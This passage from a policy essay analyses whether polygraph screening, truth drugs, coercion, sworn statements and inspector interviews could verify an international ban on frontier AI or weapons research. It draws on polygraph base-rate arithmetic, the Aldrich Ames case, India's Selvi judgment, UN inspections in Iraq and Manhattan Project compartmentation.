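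Inspectors could not tell from the number of failed tests whether anybody was breaking the ban, let alone who. If all 50,000 researchers were innocent, about 8,000 would fail, and if 20 were violators, about 8,013 would. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 80 in either direction, and misjudging the false-positive rate by one percentage point would throw off the inspectors' expected total by 500. Even a country that fully complied with the ban would produce thousands of failed tests, which a hostile government could cite as evidence of cheating.

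The pattern of failures could help, as Orlansky hoped, if the violators all work in the same place. Suppose that all 20 work in one laboratory with a staff of 40. About 19 of the 40 would fail, compared with six or seven in an innocent laboratory of that size. Even if inspectors tested 1,250 such laboratories, it is very unlikely that any innocent one would have that many failures by chance. So screening could in principle identify the guilty laboratory, even when it could not tell which people were violators.

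This works only if violators make up a large part of a group that inspectors can already identify, and if one person's false alarm is independent of a colleague's. The second assumption is doubtful. If a newspaper has just accused a laboratory of cheating, its whole staff may come to the test afraid that nobody will believe them, and that fear could cause a cluster of false alarms.

### Testing people again

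The 8,000 suspects could be tested again. If the errors on the second test are independent of those on the first, 13 violators and 1,280 truthful people fail both. The table shows how many of each fail every test as more rounds are added.

| Rounds | Violators still flagged | Truthful people still flagged | Share of flagged who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7,997 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 13 | 1,280 | 1% |
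| 3 | 10 | 205 | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 33 | 20% |

Each round multiplies the odds that someone still on the list is a violator by five, but a fifth of the remaining violators pass. After four rounds, four out of five people on the list are still innocent, and 12 of the 20 violators have passed.

However, errors on the two tests are unlikely to be independent. A truthful researcher who failed because an accusation frightens her will probably be just as frightened the next day, and she now knows that she is under suspicion. A violator who passed because he believes in his country's cause will probably pass again for the same reason. Suppose that half of the truthful people who failed the first test have some trait that makes them fail every time. Then about 4,640 truthful people fail the second test instead of 1,280, and the share of violators among those flagged rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

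Doctors often screen people with an imperfect test and then use a better one of a different kind, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. The National Research Council found no test more accurate than the polygraph that could follow it in the same way. It also found no serious study of how a series of different screening tests would perform.

Another option is to narrow the field before anyone takes a polygraph. The committee called this focused screening, and its example was the hundreds of detainees whom American forces had captured in Afghanistan in late 2001. A sizeable share of them might have belonged to Al Qaeda, and interrogators could ask about details few outsiders would know, such as the layout of training camps. If intelligence narrowed the 50,000 researchers to 200, of whom 10 were violators, the polygraph would flag eight of the 10 and about 30 of the others, so roughly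 one flagged person in five would be a violator. That list would be useful, but mostly because of the intelligence, which would have multiplied the odds that a given person was a violator by about 130, compared with five for the polygraph.

Testing fewer people helps only if it raises the base rate, the share of those tested who are guilty. A commission on FBI security led by William Webster, a former director of the bureau, recommended testing only the staff who could do the most harm, and claimed this would minimise the risk of false positives. The committee pointed out that fewer tests produce fewer false alarms in total, but each truthful person who is tested remains just as likely to fail. People with access to the most dangerous secrets are not necessarily more likely to betray them.

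### How American agencies chose

Every agency that screens its staff must choose between the sensitive and the strict setting. Webster's commission reported that when the CIA accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, it in effect suspended the officers concerned, some for years, and morale suffered badly.

Most of the programmes the National Research Council examined seem instead to have set a lenient pass mark. The US Department of Defense reported 8,784 counterintelligence examinations in which 290 people, about 3 per cent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. If nearly all of those were false alarms, as they would be with so few spies among those tested, the test must have been easy to pass. The committee calculated that such a programme would catch 48 per cent of serious violators if its accuracy index were 0.90, and 25 per cent if it were 0.80.

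The FBI was more lenient still. It tested about 700 of its staff after discovering that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy, and its director said that fewer than 1 per cent had results the bureau could not resolve. The committee estimated that a test with an index of 0.80 that flags 1 per cent of people would catch 13 per cent of violators. If the results were independent, a spy who took that test three times would have about a two-in-three chance of passing every time. Hanssen spied for 15 years, and the committee thought that three such tests in that time would probably not have exposed him before he had done great damage.

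The closest precedent for screening a scientific profession comes from the US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department used the polygraph only to investigate specific incidents until 1999. Then intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. In March 1999 the department began to screen about 800 people in high-risk programmes. In August it proposed to test 3,000, and that autumn Congress told it to test 13,000. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, replied in December that 800 would be enough, but Congress enlarged the programme again the following year.

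Many of the scientists objected. A panel of experts that reported to the House intelligence committee in 2000 called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence, but found that laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to it. The panel attributed this to scientists being used to precise and reliable techniques, and the polygraph is not one. Inspectors checking a ban on AI research or dangerous pathogens would be testing similar people.

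In 2001 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in light of a review it had commissioned from the National Research Council. The council's committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. The department nevertheless proposed in April 2003 to keep its existing rules, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment, and the two leading members of the Senate's energy committee also objected.

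The department gave way in stages. Its final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), ended the general screening of applicants and employees without specific cause. It now requires a polygraph test in five situations:

- A security review turns up foreign connections that warrant one.
- The employee will work on another agency's activities, and that agency requires a test.
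- The employee is moving to another agency, which asks for a test first.
- The department picks the employee for a random check.
- The department is investigating a specific incident.

The rule also forbids managers to act against anyone solely because of a test result. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007, instead of the more than 20,000 its 2003 plan could have covered. The regulation was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, in August 2026.

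The revision follows the arithmetic fairly closely. Apart from random checks and tests that other agencies demand, the Department of Energy now tests only people it already has some reason to ask about. Its decision to keep the polygraph is weaker evidence of the test's worth. Nine of the ten parties that commented on its 2005 proposal opposed mandatory screening. The department answered that Congress had ordered a polygraph programme and that it had no power to abolish one, but added that screening could still be necessary and effective in the right circumstances.

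The committee also asked what happened to employees who failed. It understood that further investigation at the department almost always cleared them, unless they had confessed during the examination. This could be because nearly all the failures were false alarms or because the investigators were not very good at finding spies, and we can't tell which from the record.

### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, an officer in the CIA's clandestine operations directorate, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. He passed the CIA's polygraph twice in that time. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes in detail how he passed, and the polygraph charts were only part of the reason.

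When Ames took the test in May 1986, he reacted to questions about whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work involved recruiting Soviet officials and that he worried the Soviets might approach him during his upcoming posting to Rome. The examiner accepted this, asked the questions again and passed him. Seven years later the FBI re-read the charts and concluded that nobody had resolved the original reaction, and that Ames had also reacted deceptively to questions about disclosing secrets. The FBI was already investigating him for espionage, so its reading was not blind. If the FBI was right, though, the test had picked up something that the examiner dismissed because Ames gave a plausible explanation.

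In 1991 the CIA tested Ames again. He showed a reaction in one session but not in the next, when a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote that he did not think Ames was a spy but was not entirely convinced, because of the money. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Retesting is supposed to separate false alarms from real ones, but here it led the CIA to pass a spy.

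The pass made Ames seem less suspicious to the team already looking for whoever had betrayed the CIA's Soviet agents. A hurried check in Bogotá also seemed to confirm his story that his Colombian wife's family was rich, and that autumn the team paused its inquiries about him.

Investigators eventually found Ames by means other than the polygraph. A joint CIA and FBI unit listed 198 employees who had access to the betrayed operations, then chose 29 for priority attention. It planned to polygraph people on the longer list whom the CIA had not tested since 1985, a group that did not include Ames. In 1992 the unit obtained his bank records and matched large deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official.

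Several polygraph examiners told the CIA's inspector general that the two examiners who tested Ames were at fault, not the test. They thought both had been too friendly, so Ames had no fear of being caught and his physical responses were unreliable. They may be right, but then an examiner's manner can make a test fail without anyone noticing at the time. Supervisors had reviewed the 1986 result and agreed with it. Ames said that the KGB had never trained him to beat the polygraph.

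One famous failure isn't enough to estimate how often the polygraph misses spies, because the public hears about spies who passed and then did enormous harm, but rarely about applicants who failed and went to work somewhere else. The case does show how much damage a false pass can do when investigators treat it as evidence of innocence. The National Research Council met officials in several agencies who believed that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. But most people are not spies, and passing a test with a lenient pass mark makes it only slightly more likely that a given person isn't one.

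### Deterrence

Defenders of screening can accept all of this and still argue that the polygraph is worth using because it deters people from breaking the rules. Ames's own account gives this some support, though a convicted spy's word on what might have stopped him is not strong evidence. When he decided to spy, he had not taken a polygraph since 1976, and he told investigators that he might not have done it if he had known he would be tested the following year. When he heard about the 1986 test, he was "very anxious and tremendously worried".

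Ames also said that passing in 1986 gave him confidence and reduced his anxiety. If so, the test might have deterred him before he began spying, but passing it made it easier for him to continue.

The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraph screening deters some violations, but was struck by the lack of scientific evidence about what produces or weakens the effect. It expected random tests to deter more than tests at fixed intervals, which is why the Department of Energy kept random checks when it gave up general screening. The Congressional Research Service cites a later report on a series of government workshops, which also concluded that the polygraph has value as a deterrent. None of this measures how many violations the test has prevented.

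Deterrence is fragile because it depends on what people believe about the test, whatever its real accuracy. The committee noted that much of the effect disappears if everyone knows that nobody fails. An agency can keep its pass mark secret from its own staff, but the parties to a treaty would presumably negotiate the procedure and see the results, so they would soon learn how lenient the test was.

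The threat of a polygraph would also have to work on people unlike Ames, who spied for money and had to hide it from his employer. A scientist in a government's secret laboratory has the employer's approval, and may be more afraid of disobeying than of a foreign examiner. Freelance violators would already face criminal penalties under a ban. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier AI research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The polygraph would then have to deter the people who carried on despite the threat of prison. It might still make a covert project harder to staff, if recruits knew they could be questioned for years afterwards.

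### Admissions and leads

The other common defence of polygraph screening is that people confess. Security officials told the National Research Council that the polygraph was far more useful than background checks for uncovering conduct that disqualified someone from a job or access to secrets. A 1983 study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment found that National Security Agency officials who decided security cases cared more about what people admitted during a polygraph than about the test result, according to the Congressional Research Service.

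This argument has merit because an admission avoids the base-rate problem. If someone describes an undeclared laboratory, inspectors can check the claim, however many innocent colleagues the test would have flagged. The Washington Post objected that a government should not make its most sensitive employment decisions by "placebo effect". But a true admission is just as useful if the person made it out of mistaken faith in the machine.

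It is much less clear that the admissions come from the people inspectors most want to find. Ames admitted in his first polygraph, in 1962, that he and a friend had got drunk and "borrowed" a delivery bicycle, but in 1986, after a year of spying, he admitted nothing. The committee could not tell how much admissions depended on the test's accuracy and how much on its reputation, and it warned against relying on screening to detect serious violators who do not confess.

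An admission can also do harm if the agency handles it badly. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA was preparing for a post in Moscow, made damaging admissions during a polygraph in 1983. The CIA dismissed him abruptly, although he already knew about some of its operations in the Soviet Union. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he grew bitter and is believed to have begun meeting the KGB in January 1985. The polygraph had exposed an unsuitable employee, but his abrupt dismissal may have helped turn him into a spy.

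Scher argues for lie detection on the grounds that even a weak signal can provide a lead, and the arithmetic gives his argument some support. In the example with 50,000 researchers, inspectors who investigated people at random would need about 2,500 investigations for each violator they found. If they investigated only those who failed the polygraph, they would need about 500. The National Research Council likewise thought that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failure should lead only to further inquiry.

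Five hundred investigations per violator is still a lot. If each took one investigator a week, following up all 8,000 failures would take more than 150 years, and the four violators who passed would have escaped scrutiny. The method is more practical for the small, high-risk groups Scher has in mind, if violators really are more common in them. It also requires a further check that can settle each case, as bank records did with Ames.

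Frank Horvath, a professor of criminal justice, told CBS News that there was no alternative to polygraph screening for catching spies, and challenged critics to name one. The National Research Council agreed that no other lie-detection technique had done better, but agencies also have background checks, interviews and financial records. Its committee found no study that measured whether adding a polygraph to those sources catches more violators. If the polygraph mostly flags people whom a financial check would have flagged anyway, the real saving is smaller than fivefold, and nobody knows by how much.

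## Can people be made to tell the truth?

Most lie-detection tests can't assess an official who refuses to answer questions. Governments have tried to overcome such refusals with truth-compelling methods, which include drugs, coercion, legal duty and any other way of making an unwilling person disclose what they know.

Someone who is made to talk may still lie, or may be sincere but wrong. Suppose inspectors ask a technician where her government keeps its undeclared centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Under pressure, she might name an empty warehouse to protect her colleagues. Or she might name the building where she last saw the centrifuges, unaware that the army has since moved them. No method can give her knowledge she doesn't have, and some can distort what she remembers.

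### Truth drugs

The idea of a truth drug came from doctors in the early twentieth century who gave women in labour morphine and scopolamine to dull the pain and erase their memory of the delivery, and noticed that the women became remarkably frank. In 1922 Robert House, a doctor in Texas, suggested using the same drugs on people suspected of lying. *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, the Indian Supreme Court's 2010 judgment on forced truth tests, recounts that House reported about half a dozen cases in which the answers later proved true, and that several of these answers helped to free convicts from prison. But that is a tiny sample, and a convict who hopes to prove his innocence wants to talk, unlike an official with a secret to keep.

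Later investigators turned to barbiturates, a class of sedatives. One of them, sodium pentothal, is a general anaesthetic at higher doses. In India, an anaesthetist would inject it slowly enough to hold the person in a trance while a forensic psychologist asked questions. The Indian government's laboratory manual claimed that it was difficult to lie in this state.

Pentothal makes people more talkative because it lowers their inhibitions. It is much less effective at making them sincere, since some can still deceive while drugged. Others become extremely suggestible or make up fanciful stories, so the drug can make their answers less accurate. Balakrishnan worried that investigators under pressure to get results would ask questions that prompted incriminating answers. He thought a drugged person was as likely to give false information as useful facts, and likely to add a lot that was irrelevant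 or incoherent.

House's subjects also remembered little or nothing of what they had said. If the same happened to a drugged scientist, she could not correct a mistake in the transcript the next day.

The drugs have had some success with the more modest task of finding out whether someone is faking memory loss. In 1948 French psychiatrists used one on Raymond Cens, an alleged Nazi collaborator who seemed to have lost his memory after a stroke. They concluded that he was faking, and a court convicted him. Their conclusion did not depend on his memories being correct.

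### The Selvi judgment

The Indian case concerned suspects and witnesses whom investigators had forced to undergo polygraph tests, a brain-wave test or interviews under the influence of drugs. Defenders of the practice argued that the tests caused no bodily harm, that the police would use the results only as leads, and that the tests were a gentler alternative to brutal "third degree" questioning. They also cited the need to prevent terrorist attacks.

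The court rejected these arguments on 5 May 2010. It held that forced tests violated the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which protects a person's choice to speak or stay silent. The judges applied that right even to the polygraph and the brain-wave test, which can reveal what someone knows without a spoken answer. They also found that forced testing violated personal liberty and prohibited it "in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise".

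The last two words matter for verifying a ban. The court noted that test results could harm a person in ways other than criminal punishment, so a treaty body working in India probably could not avoid the ruling by promising not to prosecute the scientists it tested. The judgment applies only in India, but inspectors would need a procedure that was lawful in every participating country.

The court did allow voluntary tests in criminal cases. The person must have access to a lawyer and give consent before a magistrate, and an independent body such as a hospital must carry out the test. The result itself is not admissible as evidence, but anything the police discover with its help can be admitted. This rule would suit arms inspectors, who mainly want leads.

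Balakrishnan also doubted that the tests would help in an emergency, such as a search for a bomb. They all take time to prepare and interpret, and a drugged person's statements may make sense only after investigators compare them with other people's testimony or new evidence.

### Coercive interrogation

Pain and threats can make many people talk, but a person under coercion says whatever she thinks will make it stop. If she knows the answer and her interrogators can check it quickly, she may tell the truth. If she knows nothing and they refuse to believe her, she may have to invent an answer.

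In 2002 Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a captured Libyan militant, told interrogators that Iraq had trained members of Al Qaeda to use chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Al-Libi withdrew it in 2004, saying that he had invented it to escape mistreatment.

One case can't show how often coercion produces false statements, and no ethical experiment could measure it. But the base-rate problem that undermines mass screening applies here too. Suppose interrogators coerce 100 scientists, five of whom know about a secret laboratory. Four of the five reveal where it is, and 20 of the other 95 invent a location. Now 24 scientists have named a location, and only four of them are right. The other 75 truthfully say that they know nothing, and the interrogators can't distinguish them from the one who knows and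 is holding out.

Coercion is also illegal in many places. Balakrishnan cites a 1999 ruling in which Israel's Supreme Court prohibited shaking terrorism suspects, depriving them of sleep and keeping them in uncomfortable positions for long periods. An international inspectorate could hardly adopt methods that its members' courts prohibit.

### Oaths and signed statements

The law can make it an offence to refuse to answer questions, and can deter lying with penalties for perjury. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies this approach to company accounts by requiring chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's financial reports every quarter. They can face criminal penalties if they certify false ones.

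Scher suggests a similar rule for organisations that might conduct prohibited AI research. Several employees from each organisation, perhaps five or more from different divisions, would periodically sign statements that it was neither doing nor planning such research. If each of five employees independently had a 20 per cent chance of refusing to sign a false statement, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. An organisation that chose its own signatories could make that chance much lower. Scher considers the method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

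Signed statements might improve accuracy more than drugs or threats can. A manager who could go to prison for a false statement has a reason to find out what her staff are doing before she signs, though she may still fail to discover it.

The threat of punishment works only if someone will prosecute. A government can charge people who lie to it about a company's hidden research. But if the government itself runs the secret project, its prosecutors work for the people who ordered the lie. International inspectors would then need another state to prosecute, and that state would first have to take custody of the liar.

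A national leader can also tell people that they are no longer bound to secrecy. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. This could help a leader who wants to comply with a ban but suspects that subordinates do not. However, a leader who was cheating could give the same order in public and contradict it in private.

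### The right to ask

Treaties usually give inspectors a more modest power. As Scher notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them the right to interview staff at the facilities they inspect. However, representatives of the inspected state may attend and object to questions.

The fullest record of what such interviews can achieve comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. UNSCOM (1999) listed interviews with Iraqi weapons personnel as one of its five main forms of work, along with studying Iraq's declarations, inspecting sites, examining documents and getting information from other governments.

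Until 1995 Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. When the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, met UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, in 1998, he was reminded that he had admitted personally ordering this denial, according to the record of the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*. UNSCOM also reported that for six years, until August 1997, Iraqi officials coached the people whom inspectors interviewed to support a false account of what had happened to some missile launchers.

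Inspectors exposed some of these lies without getting a witness to confess. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent. By 1995 inspectors had found evidence of much broader work, according to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that succeeded UNSCOM. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX.

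Something similar happened with biological weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the official British investigation into the Iraq war, UNSCOM reported in April 1995 a high risk that Iraq had bought certain items for prohibited work. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had produced biological agents in bulk, though it still denied putting them into weapons. This admission came five weeks before the defection that many people credit with exposing the biological programme.

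### Hussein Kamel

On 8 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had been in charge of developing and making Iraq's prohibited weapons. On 20 August, as the inspectors were preparing to leave Iraq, the Iraqis took them to a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. There, the IAEA reported, they saw more than 100 metal trunks and boxes, with documents on every category of weapon. The inspectors had not yet questioned Kamel, but his defection had already led Iraq to reveal the documents, presumably because its leaders expected him to talk and wanted to blame him for the concealment.

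UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, met Kamel in Amman two days later, with Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that Kamel told them Iraq had destroyed all its biological and chemical weapons and its missiles. He said he himself had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed. But he also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints and production moulds, and that a special guard force was hiding two launchers and computer disks with information on the nuclear programmes.

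The inspectors could check some of this at once. Zifferero showed Kamel a document that someone had supposedly sent him in Iraq. Kamel called it a forgery, as the inspectors had already concluded. Kamel also called in a Major Ezzeddin, who confirmed that he had kept two missile moulds hidden on his farm until 1992 but knew nothing about the launchers.

Other answers were less useful as evidence. When Kamel said that Iraq had made very few missile warheads for biological weapons, Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Since Ekéus had supplied the number, Kamel's agreement did little to confirm it. A witness can accept a questioner's suggestion even without being drugged.

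The inspectors also had reasons to distrust Kamel. He claimed to have had no part in the regime's wrongdoing, although he had run its weapons programmes. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after inspections started, and soon afterwards said that it had done so before the inspectors came. Iraq had told the IAEA that in August 1990 it began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international safeguards. Kamel denied this, but the IAEA treated the programme as real.

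Ekéus later told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed all its stockpiles. Iraq had never proved that it had destroyed many of its biological weapons and some of its chemical ones, and it could not account for stocks of the material used to grow bacteria.

For years the public knew Kamel mainly as the man who had exposed Iraq's deceptions. Newsweek reported his claim that the stockpiles had been destroyed only in its issue of 3 March 2003. According to Democracy Now!, a CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", but UNSCOM's note confirms that Kamel had made the claim. Nobody could ask him about it again because he was killed in 1996, shortly after he returned to Iraq, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*.

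### Private interviews in 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, had replaced UNSCOM. Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted that month, gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA the right to interview people privately, in Iraq or abroad.

In *An Update on Inspection*, his report to the Security Council on 27 January, Blix (2003) explained why inspectors needed to interview witnesses in private. Earlier interviews had produced much valuable information, but Iraqi officials, known as minders, had interrupted some of them and clearly intimidated the witnesses. Still, according to RFE/RL, Blix told reporters that month that interviews with minders present were "not useless".

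The new right to private interviews produced almost nothing at first. Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of about 400 people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and later added 80, but UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. Blix's inspectors asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at Iraq's own monitoring directorate. A later joint statement by UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003) put the number of requests at 16, still with no private interviews. By 7 March, before the war began, 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked had accepted its terms.

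Blix suggested that the scientists may have wanted evidence that they had not said anything their government disliked. Someone who speaks to inspectors alone can't prove afterwards that she kept quiet. For a frightened witness, a minder is also a protection, because he can confirm what she said. A legal right to privacy doesn't replace that.

Iraq insisted that it had no prohibited weapons left, and Blix responded by pointing out discrepancies. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document gave the number as 13,000. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had also left out of its latest declaration some 650 kg of material for growing bacteria, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. When the foreign minister wrote that Iraq had declared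 all such imports, Blix told the Council, "This is not evidence." He did not presume that Iraq still had such weapons, or that it had none.

The inspectors withdrew on 18 March and the American-led invasion began the next day. The Iraq Survey Group, which then led the search for the weapons, had access to prisoners, sites and documents that the UN never had. Kamel and the Iraqi government had been right about the stockpiles. According to Arms Control Today, the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war.

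Iraq had still been hiding things from the UN. David Kay, Duelfer's predecessor at the Iraq Survey Group, reported in October 2003 that Iraqi scientists and officials admitted deliberately withholding information. His team had also found equipment and activities Iraq should have declared, including a secret network of laboratories run by its intelligence service. Even a perfect lie detector could therefore have misled inspectors who asked too vague a question. A scientist might have been lying when she denied hiding anything from the UN, but telling the truth when she denied that Iraq had chemical weapons.

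It was reasonable to give the denials little weight, because an Iraqi scientist sitting beside a minder would have denied that there were weapons whether or not they existed. Her denial therefore barely changed the odds that they did. But the same reasoning did not justify treating Iraq's unconvincing denials as evidence that it had weapons, as some governments did.

### What made testimony useful

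Kamel's most useful statements were those inspectors could follow up. For example, he told them that people in the military industries had been asked to take documents home, and he predicted "a new war of searches". In January 2003 inspectors found about 3,000 pages in a scientist's house, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq replied that researchers sometimes took work home, and that may also have been true.

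His claim about the stockpiles was far harder to check, because Iraq had destroyed weapons without inspectors present and kept too few records to prove it. Blix suggested that budgets, requests for funds, bills of lading and production reports might provide the missing evidence. A state that gives up a weapon can avoid this problem by having inspectors watch the destruction. Otherwise, even a truthful witness may not be able to convince them later.

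Witnesses also need to be safe long after the interview ends. UN News (2003) reported that Blix was ready to interview scientists outside Iraq if they agreed. But a scientist who leaves her family behind can still be afraid to speak, and Kamel's death shows that an informant who returns home may be in danger months later. After the regime fell, officials no longer had to fear Saddam, and some spoke candidly to the Iraq Survey Group. Others, now held by people who might put them on trial, played down their own roles because they feared prosecution, according to the group's *Regime Strategic Intent*.

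Keeping the state out of interviews is difficult. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews about AI research, to guard against misconduct by inspectors. That is a sensible protection against foreign inspectors who bully people or seek commercial secrets, but it could also bring back the government minder. A lawyer chosen by the witness might offer similar protection without reporting to the government. Inspectors could also interview everyone at a laboratory privately for the same length of time, so that nobody attracted suspicion by being interviewed.

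Inspectors under a negotiated ban would probably have less power than those in Iraq, who worked under a mandate that the Security Council imposed after a war. UNMOVIC warned that the Iraq inspectors' authority to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for future inspections. But a state that joined a ban willingly might cooperate more. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors as a way to build confidence.

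Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include staff interviews among six layers of checks on large AI projects. They argue that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, but call the effectiveness of interviews unclear because it depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Iraq's six years of coached interviews are a reason not to rely on this layer alone. The paper focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and the large workforce behind them would give inspectors more people whose stories might conflict. Inspectors would still need evidence from outside the interviews to tell which story was false.

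## Why does questioning miss a covert project?

When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they knew the country had once run weapons programmes, and they had the names of thousands of people who had worked on them. Inspectors looking for a covert project, meaning prohibited work that someone deliberately hides from them, may have no known past programme or list of names to start from. Without a lead, they can only question people who might work on the project, such as members of a profession, and hope to reach someone who does.

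### Questioning one person in ten

Suppose a covert project has 50 members, all from a profession whose members inspectors can list, and inspectors question a random 10 per cent of that profession. Each project member has a 90 per cent chance of not being picked. If all 50 know what the project is for, the chance that none of them is picked is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Inspectors therefore have about a 99.5 per cent chance of questioning at least one person who knows.

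If only five of the 50 know, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Anyone drawn who knows may also lie successfully. If the test catches 80 per cent of liars, each of the five has an 8 per cent chance of being drawn and then failing it (0.1 × 0.8), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34 per cent.

| Members who know the purpose | Chance of questioning at least one of them | Chance that at least one of them fails the test |
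|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 5, none of them on the inspectors' list | 0% | 0% |

The project has 50 members in every row. The first four rows differ only in compartmentation, the practice of dividing secret work so that most participants know only their own part. Compartmentation reduces the chance of exposing the project more than a weak test does. If all 50 members knew the purpose, even a test that caught only 40 per cent of liars would give an 87 per cent chance of exposure. If only five knew, inspectors with the better test would have to question 56 per cent of the profession to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the project. In a profession of 50,000, that is about 28,000 people.

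These figures assume that the draw is random, that everyone who knows the purpose denies it, and that one person's test result is independent of another's. The last assumption has little effect here. If the five all passed or all failed together, the chance of exposure would be 33 per cent instead of 34, because inspectors who reach any of them usually reach only one. The figures also count a single failed test as exposure, which is generous, since hundreds of innocent people would fail in the same round.

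The completeness of the list matters much more. If only two of the five are on it, the chance of exposure drops to 15 per cent. A list of researchers compiled from publications and company payrolls could easily omit military scientists who have never published.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose whom to question. If the state chooses, it can present only people who know nothing about the project, and inspectors have no chance of exposing it, however many they interview. Iraq's list of names left out most of the people inspectors already knew about. A state can also refuse interviews altogether. Other governments will find that suspicious, but a refusal does not show what the state is hiding, because states also refuse access to protect legitimate military secrets.

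### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build the first atomic bombs broke no treaty, but it shows how little most participants in a huge secret project need to know. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from the project's own personnel report. In 22 months, the project went from little more than a theory to employing 125,310 people. Because of constant turnover, its contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein, a historian, estimates that 485,000 of these were made before the bombing of Japan in August 1945, which would be about one American in 250.

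Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand of the Manhattan Project's workers at most. Most of the others built and ran the plants that made the bomb's uranium and plutonium. Badge colors showed how much each worker was allowed to know. According to the Nuclear Museum, top physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges, and their superiors told them only what they needed for their own jobs.

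Bill Wilcox, who worked at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be working on. He was told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!", as he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* Gladys Owens operated one of the machines that enriched the uranium. A speaker at a panel discussion reported by Oak Ridge National Laboratory recalled that she told him years later, "I didn't have any idea what I was doing." Many employees learned what they had been working on from radio reports about Hiroshima, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

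If a neutral inspector had asked Owens in 1944 whether she was helping to build a new kind of bomb, she could have said no and passed even a perfect lie-detection test. A question about her daily work would have been more useful, because she could have described the machine she operated and a physicist might have recognised it. Wilcox could have confirmed that he was doing secret work, but so could many other Americans during the war.

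Compartmentation alone would not have protected a project of this size from inspectors who could question its workers freely. If 1 per cent of the peak workforce, about 1,250 people, knew the project's purpose, inspectors who questioned 300 workers at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. Looking for white badges would have improved their chances. But the inspectors would have needed to know that the sites existed, and the US government would have had to let them in.

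### Biopreparat

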